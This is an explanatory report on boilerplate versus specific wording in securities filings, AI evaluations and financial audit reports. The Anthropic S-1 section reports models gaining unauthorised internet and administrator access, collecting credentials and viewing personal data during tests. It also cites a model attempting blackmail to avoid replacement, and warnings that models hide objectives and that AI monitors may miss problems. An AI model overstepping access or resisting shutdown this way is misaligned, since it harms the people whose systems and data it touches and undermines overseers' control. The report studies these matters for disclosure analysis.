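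## How specific are companies' securities filings about AI?

Investors can sue a company if its securities filings mislead them and they lose money. US rules also explicitly discourage boilerplate in these filings. What companies say about AI in them is therefore a good test of whether legal pressure produces specific statements.

### The rule against generic risks

The rule on risk factors is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of requirements for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it risky, give each one a subheading that adequately describes it, and explain concisely how it affects the company or its securities. Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

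The SEC revised the rule in 2020, partly because risk sections kept getting longer. Companies must now put risks that "could apply generically to any registrant or any offering" at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". A company whose risk section is longer than 15 pages must also summarize it in no more than two pages.

The heading works like the transfer test, with every other company as the comparison. "AI tools may produce inaccurate results, which could harm our reputation" belongs under that heading because it would be true of almost any company whose staff use a chatbot. A maker of hospital software could move the risk into the main section by explaining that doctors use its model to choose drug doses.

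The rule still lets a warning that every AI developer could use word for word stay in the main section, because the warning would not apply to a company in another industry, such as a supermarket. The SEC also discourages generic risks but does not ban them, and each company initially decides which of its risks are generic.

### When a warning protects the company

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies another reason to be specific. It protects them from investors' lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts, that turn out to be wrong. One way to qualify is to label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could lead to a different result. The congressional report on the bill said boilerplate warnings would not be enough.

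Suppose a company forecasts that its AI assistant will halve the cost of customer service. The warning "Results may differ because of technological and competitive factors" could accompany almost any forecast. Investors would learn much more if the company disclosed that the assistant still passes 40 per cent of calls to a person, and that the forecast assumes this share will fall to 15 per cent.

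A company can keep its protection even if its warning is vague, because the Act also protects a forward-looking statement if the investors cannot prove that whoever made it knew it was false. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court found the company's cautionary language too vague to be meaningful, but American Express still won because the investors had not adequately alleged such knowledge.

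Companies can also be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. A federal appeals court in California allowed investors to pursue such claims against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, both over users' personal data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

### How many companies warn about AI

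Warnings about AI have spread quickly. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, combining keyword searches with closer reading. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in the 2024 filings. Among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, the share rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, according to the Conference Board, a business research group. Its data are a year newer, and larger companies probably use more AI and employ more lawyers, which could explain the higher share.

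Neither percentage shows how many companies describe an AI system of their own. A keyword search counts a filing that says "AI may expose us to new regulation" the same as one with a page about a model that failed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many disclosures were generic or lacked detail on what the company was doing to reduce the risk. In the Conference Board's count, the most common AI risk was reputational damage, which 38 per cent of companies cited. A company can warn about this consequence without identifying anything its AI might do wrong.

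### Whether investors respond to detail

Hope, Hu and Lu tested whether specific risk factors matter to investors. They scored annual reports by their density of names and figures. After controlling for many other characteristics, they found that the market reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors. Financial analysts were also better able to assess the underlying risk of these companies.

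The association was statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the effect could still be small. A stronger reaction suggests that investors learned something, whether good or bad for the company. Companies with more news to report may also write more specifically, in which case investors may have been reacting partly to the news itself. The study predates the spread of AI risk factors, and a reader who understands what a named supplier means for a company may not be able to interpret a named model or test.

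### Pressure from regulators

SEC staff review companies' filings and send comment letters like the one Eagle Materials received. In June 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the division responsible for these reviews, said his staff would check whether a company defined AI clearly, tailored its account of the risks, focused on its own current or planned uses, and had a reasonable basis for its claims. A comment letter puts only mild pressure on a company, which can respond by adding a sentence or by arguing that the matter is not material.

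The SEC's enforcement cases have mostly concerned false claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the agency settled, without a fine, with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice software for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the software eliminated the need for human order-takers, although most orders still required human help. The SEC could prove this claim false because it described what a specific product did. A company that writes only that it is "exploring AI across the business" runs much less risk of being charged with making a false claim.

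In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the SEC require companies to define what they mean by AI and disclose how their board oversees it, if it does. Companies would also report separately on AI's effects on their internal operations and on their consumer products, where those effects are material. The committee cited figures showing that 60 per cent of S&P 500 companies considered AI a material risk but only 15 per cent disclosed anything about board oversight. Its recommendations do not bind the SEC. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, responded that existing rules cover the material effects of new developments and that the agency should resist writing prescriptive requirements for each one.

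In a December 2024 notice, the Canadian Securities Administrators, which coordinates Canada's provincial regulators, told companies to avoid boilerplate about AI and to explain how they use AI and what specific risks this creates for them.

EU law has the strictest rules on generic wording, though they are not aimed at AI. The risk factors in a prospectus, the document companies publish when offering securities to the public, must be material and specific to the issuer or the securities. A 2024 amendment bans generic risk factors and those that serve only as disclaimers. A European prospectus should not include the generic wording that an American company can move to the end of its risk section.

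### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic amended the document on 2 November and that its shares began trading later that month. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its own statement confidentially. A company that does this doesn't have to publish the statement until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

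Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of its filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's section is about six times the length at which the SEC requires a summary. It would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute, based on the word count in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

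A company going public faces more legal risk from a misleading statement than one already listed. The 1995 Act's protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings, so the company has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine under which a sufficiently specific warning can stop a forecast from misleading investors. The company can also be liable for a material error in its registration statement even if nobody intended to deceive.

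Parts of Anthropic's risk section are specific. For example, it names SpaceX and Microsoft among the few customers and distribution channels that produce much of the company's revenue. The passages on how its models behave are less consistently specific. Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", a sentence that OpenAI or Google could use unchanged. It also warns that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could hurt its business even if its own models were not at fault.

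The most alarming passage in Anthropic's S-1 is rather impersonal. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and later mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures by any company going public. Both have a point, because few companies tell investors that their product might threaten humanity, but in this passage Anthropic gives no probability and doesn't say whether it shares the concerns.

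### The registration statement and the system cards

Anthropic had already described many of the same risks in its technical documents. The table compares wording from the registration statement, as the press quoted or summarised it, with what Anthropic published in August and September.

| Subject | Registration statement | Technical documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden misalignment | Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely"; four stated limitations |
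| Chemical and biological weapons | The most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give meaningful help to malicious actors | Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Safeguards | "Incomplete"; "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agentic tests less often than any other model evaluated |
| Access to outside systems | Four models gained unauthorised access during tests | The same four incidents; a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe |

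Only the right-hand column includes a model name or a rating. But Anthropic is careful in the registration statement not to present past events as hypothetical. Although "have been and may in the future again be" is a legal formula, investors can learn from it that someone has already got round the safeguards. A company that wrote only "may be circumvented" would risk the kind of claim that Alphabet and Facebook faced.

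Anthropic's account of the four incidents is the most specific passage on model behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that a testing partner's configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although the models' instructions indicated that they were not. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

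Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives a better idea of how far to trust that account. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was discovered after Anthropic began assembling transcripts to share with METR. A wider search then flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic used Claude to review.

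An investor would need to read both documents to see a possible weakness in that search. Anthropic warns in the registration statement that AI systems assigned to assess other models have themselves shown misaligned behaviour, and that its monitoring may miss subtle problems. This sounds abstract to a reader who doesn't know that Claude carried out the second stage of the search. The warnings don't show that the search missed anything, but they are a reason to want an outside check.

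The treatment of blackmail is less satisfactory. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic warns that future models might show "behaviour resembling blackmail" to avoid a shutdown, but does not say that Claude behaves this way now. Yet in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one fictional scenario in which it faced replacement. Anthropic has since released several newer models, and behaviour in a contrived test may never occur in ordinary use, so Anthropic may well be right not to say this of today's Claude. But the 84 per cent figure would be more useful to an investor than a warning about what future models might do.

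The registration statement is sometimes more specific than a system card. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also discusses who would be liable if an AI agent injured someone or damaged expensive equipment. A system card is organised around what a model can do and may not cover who would pay for the damage.

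Some of the remaining difference comes from Item 105, which requires companies to explain how each risk affects them or their securities. Anthropic therefore presents even a threat to humanity as something that could hurt its business. Chakravorti argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already partly serve that purpose, though largely on terms Anthropic chooses.

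SEC staff may have asked Anthropic for more detail before the shares went on sale. They normally publish their comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so any correspondence about model behaviour could become public from about mid-December 2026.

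## Why do companies and auditors fall back on standard wording?

US securities law gives companies reasons to be specific about AI, but many still write sentences that would fit any company, as do auditors and evaluators. Fear of liability, dependence on the client, a lack of agreed criteria, and the habit of reusing wording that has already passed review probably explain most of this. The evidence for these causes in AI is uneven, and much of it comes from people who sell evaluations or campaign for particular rules.

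### Fear of being proved wrong

A detailed claim is easier to prove false than a vague one, so an auditor who puts a figure on a model's biological risk is more exposed than one who writes only that the developer "has a process for managing biological risk".

Each extra finding also increases the auditor's risk of making an error. Suppose every finding has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A report with ten findings then has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, of containing at least one error. If the fee is the same regardless of the number of findings, the auditor has a good reason to include fewer.

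NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a Commerce Department report, cites a comment from ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts criteria for AI audits. ForHumanity thought that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, an AI audit should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. NTIA did not endorse this opinion. Its own view was that auditors must disclose their scope and methods, especially when they weigh several factors instead of applying an agreed standard.

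A yes-or-no conclusion can still be specific. "Did the model refuse at least 95 per cent of these 500 requests?" has a clear answer, although readers won't learn whether the model refused 95 per cent or all of them. The bigger danger is that a nervous auditor will choose an easier question, such as whether the developer tests refusals at all.

No one yet knows how large the legal risk is. When an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, it is almost entirely unresolved whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is liable, according to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a set of interviews by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI verifiers. Fathom argues that this open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators. But METR and SecureBio publish detailed findings despite the same uncertainty, so fear of liability can't explain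 every vague report. It may matter more to firms that sign formal opinions for customers to rely on.

Developers have their own legal reasons to prefer a simple pass. Under one of California's new laws on AI auditors, an audit can help a company reduce its liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to licensed verification, unless the other side showed otherwise. A company that wants to use an audit in court will probably value the conclusion more than pages of caveats that an opposing lawyer could quote.

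### Who pays, and who gets invited back

An auditor who hopes to work for the same client next year has a reason to leave out unwelcome detail. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst at one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused would lose market share at once, while any penalty for an inflated rating was years away and never large enough to threaten the firm.

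Scholl acknowledges that a bad audit can ruin an auditor. Arthur Andersen's clients left it after the collapse of Enron, an energy company it had audited. But the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000.

The comparison with credit ratings is about lenient verdicts, and a AAA rating was not vague. An auditor who would never publish a false conclusion might still please a client by making a true one less informative. This is harder to document because readers can't see what was left out. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but it fits METR and Redwood's admission that worry about deterring developers affected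 how they wrote up the Hugging Face incident. Brundage and colleagues also warn that evaluators may soften their criticism to keep their access to future models.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models, and its use of companies' products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees either, but Brundage and colleagues found that they seldom publish much about their tests. The UK's institute is a partial exception. Security could explain some of this silence, so it doesn't prove that the institutes are protecting their access.

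Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private firms to regulate AI developers. Clark co-founded Anthropic. They argue that credit rating agencies failed in the 2008 financial crisis because the law shielded them from liability for errors and no government body formally oversaw their work. Under their proposal, a government would measure the results each private regulator achieved and could suspend or revoke its licence. Competitors would also have a reason to expose a firm that cheated.

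Scholl replies that governments had certified the rating agencies too. Both accounts can be right, because a government can certify a firm without checking its work. Hadfield and Clark concede that private regulators might collude with their clients, that their model depends on governments being willing to act, and that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. An evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

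In Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, the defenders add that the verifier would design and run the tests instead of the developer. That would make it harder for a developer to choose flattering tests, but the developer could still choose a lenient verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose their verifiers and recommends compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, which would stop developers from shopping around but would also weaken the competition meant to improve the tests.

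Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep clients. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for evaluation work, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds.

The threat of losing a licence might improve verifiers' verdicts more than their wording. A government that tracks accidents could catch a verifier that approved a dangerous model, but one that wrote a correct, uninformative report would keep its licence unless the rules also required detail.

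### No agreed pass mark

An auditor who certifies that a developer has a procedure for assessing biological risk can point to a policy, signatures and meeting minutes. To certify that the risk is low, the auditor must decide how low is low enough and defend that choice. Without an agreed standard, certifying the procedure is much safer for the auditor.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner piece by a Fathom author, calls independent verification a "crash test" for AI products. Car crash tests work because engineers have agreed on the speed, the dummy and the injuries that count against the car. Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that AI has "no hard standards" for what counts as sufficient testing or a sufficient safety measure. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said that "a hundred percent of the time" she has to help clients define a good result. The resulting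 test can suit the client's product well, but the client helps set the pass mark, and nobody can compare the result with another firm's.

The science of evaluating AI agents is also weak. Brown explained that an outside auditor often has to test an agent one component at a time and then say, "given the sum, we think it's probably safe to use". An auditor could say that about any agent, even after months of honest work. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system and then to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

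Vague claims by developers make the auditor's problem worse. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders mostly measure what models can do and seldom verify particular claims, partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to verify. Developers often set a very high bar for unacceptable risk in their safety frameworks, and they are often imprecise about how well their safeguards work.

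A lack of agreed criteria is probably the best-supported explanation for auditors' standard wording. The practitioners' accounts match Europe's platform audits, in which auditors mostly checked procedures. But an evaluator can report who paid for the work, or that it had four days with a model, without an agreed standard of acceptable risk. Reports in the *Audit Cards* survey were weakest on these facts, so something else must explain those gaps.

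### Copying what has already passed

If a company's lawyers, security staff and press office all approved a paragraph about testing last year, and no regulator objected to it, the company can reuse it without another review. If an engineer adds a figure, all three departments have to read the paragraph again, and any of them could ask for the figure to be removed. It is therefore safest for the engineer to update the date and leave the rest of the wording unchanged.

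Auditors also copy standard wording because experienced readers treat any departure from it as a warning. An auditor who rewrites a sentence only to make it clearer may alarm these readers.

Legal requirements can strengthen the habit of using standard wording. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law. The easiest way to find out what the minimum is is to read a report that a regulator has already accepted.

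There is less direct evidence for imitation in statements about AI than for the other three causes. Similar wording doesn't prove imitation, because two developers may have used the same template or run the same test. More convincing evidence would be a phrase that appeared in one company's filing, drew no objection from the regulator, and then appeared in filings by other clients of the same law firm.

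### Why silence should give a company away

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that companies can be expected to disclose bad news even if no law requires it. Companies with good news will publish it, so buyers will think less of those that stay silent. The best of the silent companies will then want to publish too, and this continues until only the worst company is left, with nothing to gain from publishing.

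Suppose three developers sell equally capable models and have all run the same safety test. Customers who knew the results would pay $100 a month for A's model, $50 for B's and $30 for C's. At first, customers know these three values but not which developer each belongs to.

| Silent companies | What customers pay a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | ($100 + $50 + $30) ÷ 3 = $60 | A, who would get $100 |
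| B and C | ($50 + $30) ÷ 2 = $40 | B, who would get $50 |
| C | $30 | Nobody |

C publishes nothing, but customers still work out its result. If the same happened with AI developers, boilerplate would be harmless, because readers would assume the worst plausible result whenever a paragraph was vague. Stanford's transparency index, which isn't limited to safety, suggests that this doesn't happen. The wide gap between its highest and lowest scores would be hard to sustain if customers heavily penalised silence.

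### Where the argument breaks down for AI

The example assumes that customers can check what A publishes. If they can't, C can publish the same claim, and customers will go back to paying $60 for each model. A then earns $40 less, and C $30 more, than if customers could check. Customers' inability to check claims may explain boilerplate better than it explains silence, since every developer can write that its testing was rigorous. In Chaudhury's study, readers could seldom validate the model makers' claims. Checking also takes time and access. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before release, although under the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

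Customers must also notice when something is missing. Suppose A has published, but three quarters of customers still assume that a silent company is average and pay $60, while the rest pay $40. A silent company then gets an average of 0.75 × $60 + 0.25 × $40 = $55, so B is better off saying nothing. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what their reports should include, which makes an omission hard to spot. Boilerplate hides it further by filling the space where the result should be, so even an attentive reader may not know whether the developer ran the test.

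Suppose publishing also costs $30 per customer. A still publishes, because $70 is more than the $60 it would get if all three stayed silent. B would be left with only $20, so it stays silent along with C, and customers pay $40 for either model because they can no longer tell a fairly good result from the worst one. A real developer that publishes also risks lawsuits, helping its competitors and, as Brundage and colleagues mention, hostile press coverage of the incidents it reports. Some details could also help people do harm.

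The argument assumes that companies already know their results. The Software Alliance, a trade group known as BSA, told NTIA that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine their systems less thoroughly and find fewer problems. This claim is partly self-interested, since BSA's members would be subject to such a rule, but the incentive is real because a developer can avoid having to publish a test result by not running the test.

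Finally, customers have to value the good news. A person buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because a fire would harm them. Scholl argues that some buyers of AI may see light oversight as a sign that the developer is concentrating on features, in part because they would not suffer all the harm from a disaster. If the main victims of a biological attack would be strangers, a customer may not pay more for a model that is harder to misuse.

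### What each cause predicts

Each cause should respond to a different change in the rules.

| Cause | If this changes | Wording should change like this | Evidence against the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The law protects auditors who report detailed findings in good faith | More findings per report, with figures and margins of error | Protected auditors still give bare yes-or-no conclusions |
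| Payment and repeat business | Someone other than the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and guarantees access | More specific criticism, even with the same template | Auditors paid from a pool are as vague as those the developer hired |
| Missing criteria | Auditors get an agreed threshold for a particular risk | Conclusions about the size of the risk, where there were only conclusions about procedures | Auditors have a threshold but still certify only procedures |
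| Imitation | Regulators demand new content | Varied wording at first, then growing similarity between companies and from year to year | Reports stay distinct long after the first round of reviews |

Liability should also affect disclosures of good and bad news differently. A company that fears lawsuits from investors has reason to be precise about what could go wrong and vague about how safe its product is. If it is equally vague about both, fear of lawsuits is probably not the cause.

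A single reform can weaken one of these causes and strengthen another. A new reporting standard gives auditors criteria, but it also gives them sentences to copy, so their reports might become more specific in the first year and less so by the fourth. Researchers who studied only the first year would judge the reform a success and miss the later decline.

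## What happened when financial auditors had to name specific risks?

Financial auditors faced complaints about boilerplate long before AI evaluators did. Until about 2013, an auditor in most countries could publish nearly the same text about an oil company and a supermarket chain. Regulators then required auditors to describe the most difficult parts of each audit, and researchers have been measuring the results for more than a decade.

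### The old report and its replacement

The old audit report consisted of standard paragraphs about what an audit covers, followed by an opinion on the accounts. Most companies on the large stock markets received a clean opinion, meaning the auditor had no material objection. *The art of conversation* (Minutti-Meza, 2021) compares the report to a vehicle emissions test, where the owner learns that the car passed but not how it compared with other cars.

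The auditors knew much more than this. They spend a good part of an audit questioning management's estimates, such as the cost of finishing a half-built factory, and they take the hardest cases to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. Shareholders heard nothing of these discussions, and after the 2008 financial crisis many of them wanted to know what was said.

The UK acted first. In June 2013 its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), told auditors to describe the risks of material misstatement that had most affected their work. Auditors also had to disclose how large an error must be to count as material, and explain the scope of the audit. The rules initially covered companies with a premium listing in London. Boilerplate was already a worry, and 52 per cent of the 31 responses to the final consultation mentioned it.

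The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) followed in January 2015 with ISA 701, which introduced key audit matters. According to the IAASB's *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015), companies had warned that key audit matters would be boilerplate and repeat what was already in the accounts. But investors strongly supported them, and the board went ahead. Nearly 70 jurisdictions besides the UK adopted similar rules.

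The US version is AS 3101, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) issued in 2017. It has applied to the largest listed companies since June 2019 and to most others since December 2020.

### ISA 701 step by step

The IAASB's *ISA 701, Communicating Key Audit Matters in the Independent Auditor's Report* sets out a process of elimination. Suppose an auditor has discussed 12 matters with the audit committee of a company that builds wind farms.

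1. The auditor starts with those 12 matters. Anything the auditor never raised with the directors cannot be a key audit matter.
2. The auditor keeps the ones that needed significant attention, taking three things into account: where the risk of a material misstatement was higher, where management had to make difficult judgements, and which events or transactions during the year had a significant effect on the audit. Five matters remain.
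3. From these, the auditor chooses the matters of most significance in this year's audit. ISA 701 doesn't set a number, but it warns against long lists. The auditor picks two.
4. For each one, the auditor explains why it was among the most significant and how the audit addressed it, and points to any related note in the accounts.

Under the slightly different American test, a critical audit matter must relate to accounts or disclosures that are material to the financial statements and have required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor. An easy audit could therefore have none, whereas the international test is relative, so even a fairly easy audit will usually have a most significant matter to report.

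ISA 701 advises auditors to relate each matter directly to the company's circumstances and to avoid "generic or standardized language". This is most important when the same issue comes up every year or throughout an industry. The advice is in the standard's explanatory material, not its numbered requirements.

> **This invented example is the generic version.** Profit on long-term contracts was a key audit matter because it involves significant judgement. We evaluated management's assumptions and tested a sample of contracts.

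> **Invented example, specific version.** Profit on the Harrow Bank wind farm was a key audit matter because the project is 11 months late and management cut its estimate of the remaining costs by £14 million in December. We compared the new estimate with quotations from three suppliers and with the final costs of four earlier projects.

The second version is far more useful, but the auditor still hasn't disclosed whether the new estimate looked reasonable. ISA 701 allows this, because the auditor may describe the approach, the procedures, the outcome, any key observations, or some combination. The IAASB warns that reporting an outcome could give the impression of a separate opinion on one part of the accounts. EU law goes a little further by requiring auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers to include key observations "where relevant".

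The £14 million figure could also be a problem if the company had not already disclosed it. The IAASB wants new facts about a company to come from management, so an auditor should normally avoid publishing them first. The auditor could encourage the company to disclose the figure, and may include it if the explanation needs it, but leaving it out is easier.

An auditor can withhold a whole matter if the law forbids disclosure. Otherwise, the auditor can withhold it only in "extremely rare circumstances", when the harm from publishing would reasonably be expected to outweigh the public benefit. Management's opinion that publication would be harmful is not enough, and the auditor must record the reasons for withholding the matter.

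### KPMG on Rolls-Royce

KPMG's report on Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts, the best-known early example, went well beyond the UK rules. It described the risks and KPMG's procedures, and also what KPMG had found. Rolls-Royce sells aircraft engines with long service contracts, so its profit in any year depends on estimates of costs and revenue far in the future. KPMG concluded that these estimates led to "mildly cautious" profit recognition. It found the liability for helping customers finance their purchases acceptable but "mildly optimistic", meaning the recorded liability was somewhat lower than it might have been.

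The opinion was clean, but a shareholder could still learn from these phrases which way management leaned within the range that KPMG would accept. This is close to the extra information that Minutti-Meza's car owner wanted, although KPMG did not quantify "mildly", and another firm might have used the word differently.

In the first year, many auditors did more than the rules required, according to FM Magazine's *UK auditors finding innovative ways to increase audit report transparency, says FRC* (2015). A year later, the magazine of ACCA, an accountants' professional body, reported that auditors had moved from generic to detailed wording, but that the regulator, the FRC, still saw "a widespread lack of explanations" of the auditors' own work (ACCA, 2016).

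Good examples still appear, even for recurring risks. Ho's *PCAOB Investor Panel Selects Best Critical, Key Audit Matters of 2024* lists three matters from 2024 audit reports that a panel of investors advising the PCAOB chose as outstanding. One was PwC's account of long-term contracts at Rolls-Royce, the same general subject that KPMG had covered 11 years earlier.

### Whether investors reacted

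If the new reports contained important news, share prices or trading should have moved more when they came out. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* by comparing companies that switched to the new report with companies that kept the old one, over the four years around the change.

The comparison group is meant to remove the effect of anything else that changed. If trading around the release date rose by 6 per cent among companies with new reports and 5 per cent among those with old ones, only the difference of 1 percentage point could be due to the reform.

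Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant effect on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality. This doesn't prove that the effect was zero, and the two groups of companies were not identical, because the rule applied only to those with a particular kind of listing. But the researchers would probably have detected a large effect.

Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, found evidence that investors already knew about the risks that auditors listed. The researchers found no delayed reaction over a longer period, which suggested that investors hadn't needed more time to absorb the reports. They also tested whether the risks helped to explain how the market valued the companies, and concluded that the information was relevant.

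This is to be expected when a rule discourages auditors from being the first to publish information. Minutti-Meza makes a similar point about the later standards, which leave auditors little room to add new information because the matters they report come from a list of issues that the company has usually discussed elsewhere in its annual report.

The American results are similar. An interim analysis by PCAOB staff in October 2020 found no systematic evidence that investors responded to the content of critical audit matters, though some investors said they read them and found them useful. A second analysis in December 2022 again found no significant unintended consequences from the rule, though these had been a common fear.

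Laboratory experiments have had more favourable results. *Old Institutions, New Report* (Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms, 2023) summarises several in which critical audit matters changed people's willingness to invest or their view of whether an auditor had been negligent. But participants may have only a few pages about an invented company, while professional investors have analysts' reports, news and years of accounts. The experiments show that people can use the information in critical audit matters when they don't already have it.

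Key audit matters may also help individual investors even if market prices don't react. In *Accountant komt (een beetje) uit zijn schulp* ("Auditor comes out of his shell (a little)", 2024), the Dutch shareholders' association VEB called them a handy tool for investors.

### What companies changed before publication

The reform could also have improved companies' financial statements before any investor saw an auditor's report. A finance director who knows that the auditor will write about a doubtful estimate has a reason to explain it better or choose a more defensible figure. The IAASB expected something like this, and ISA 701 mentions that companies may add to their own disclosures once they know which matters the auditor will describe.

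There is good evidence that some companies changed their disclosures when auditors had to report critical audit matters. Griffith and colleagues collected interview and questionnaire data from 30 senior auditors at seven large US firms. The auditors said they discussed likely critical audit matters with clients early and often, and that clients used the time to revise their own notes to the accounts. Statistical studies by Burke and colleagues and by Drake and colleagues also linked critical audit matters to changes in management's disclosures.

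It is less clear that the audits or the accounts improved. Unlike Gutierrez and colleagues, Lauren Reid and colleagues reported in 2019 that UK companies under the new rules showed fewer signs of managed earnings, such as just meeting or beating analysts' forecasts. Both teams had to measure quality indirectly, because nobody can observe how many errors an audit missed, and different proxies can easily produce different results.

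Naming a risk in an audit report may not alert investors to it. KPMG's report on the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a large UK contractor, listed revenue from construction contracts and the value of goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another business) among its key audit matters. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and failed the next year, and its alleged irregularities were in those same areas. But Minutti-Meza doubts that KPMG's wording would have led an investor to look more closely at the estimates. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its Carillion audits.

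### From new wording to standard modules

Seebeck and Kaya (2023), in *The Power of Words*, used language-analysis software on UK audit reports and found that they became more readable and specific after the reform. But *Tell Me More*, a study of the first two years, found that the improvements in readability and discussion of risk came mainly in the first year.

After that, the reports started to become more alike. Seebeck (2024), in *Back to where it started?*, followed UK reports over a longer period and found that three kinds of repetition increased: similarity to the company's previous report, similarity to reports on similar companies, and the share of boilerplate. Seebeck concludes that audit firms gradually built up standard blocks of text, which is consistent with imitation.

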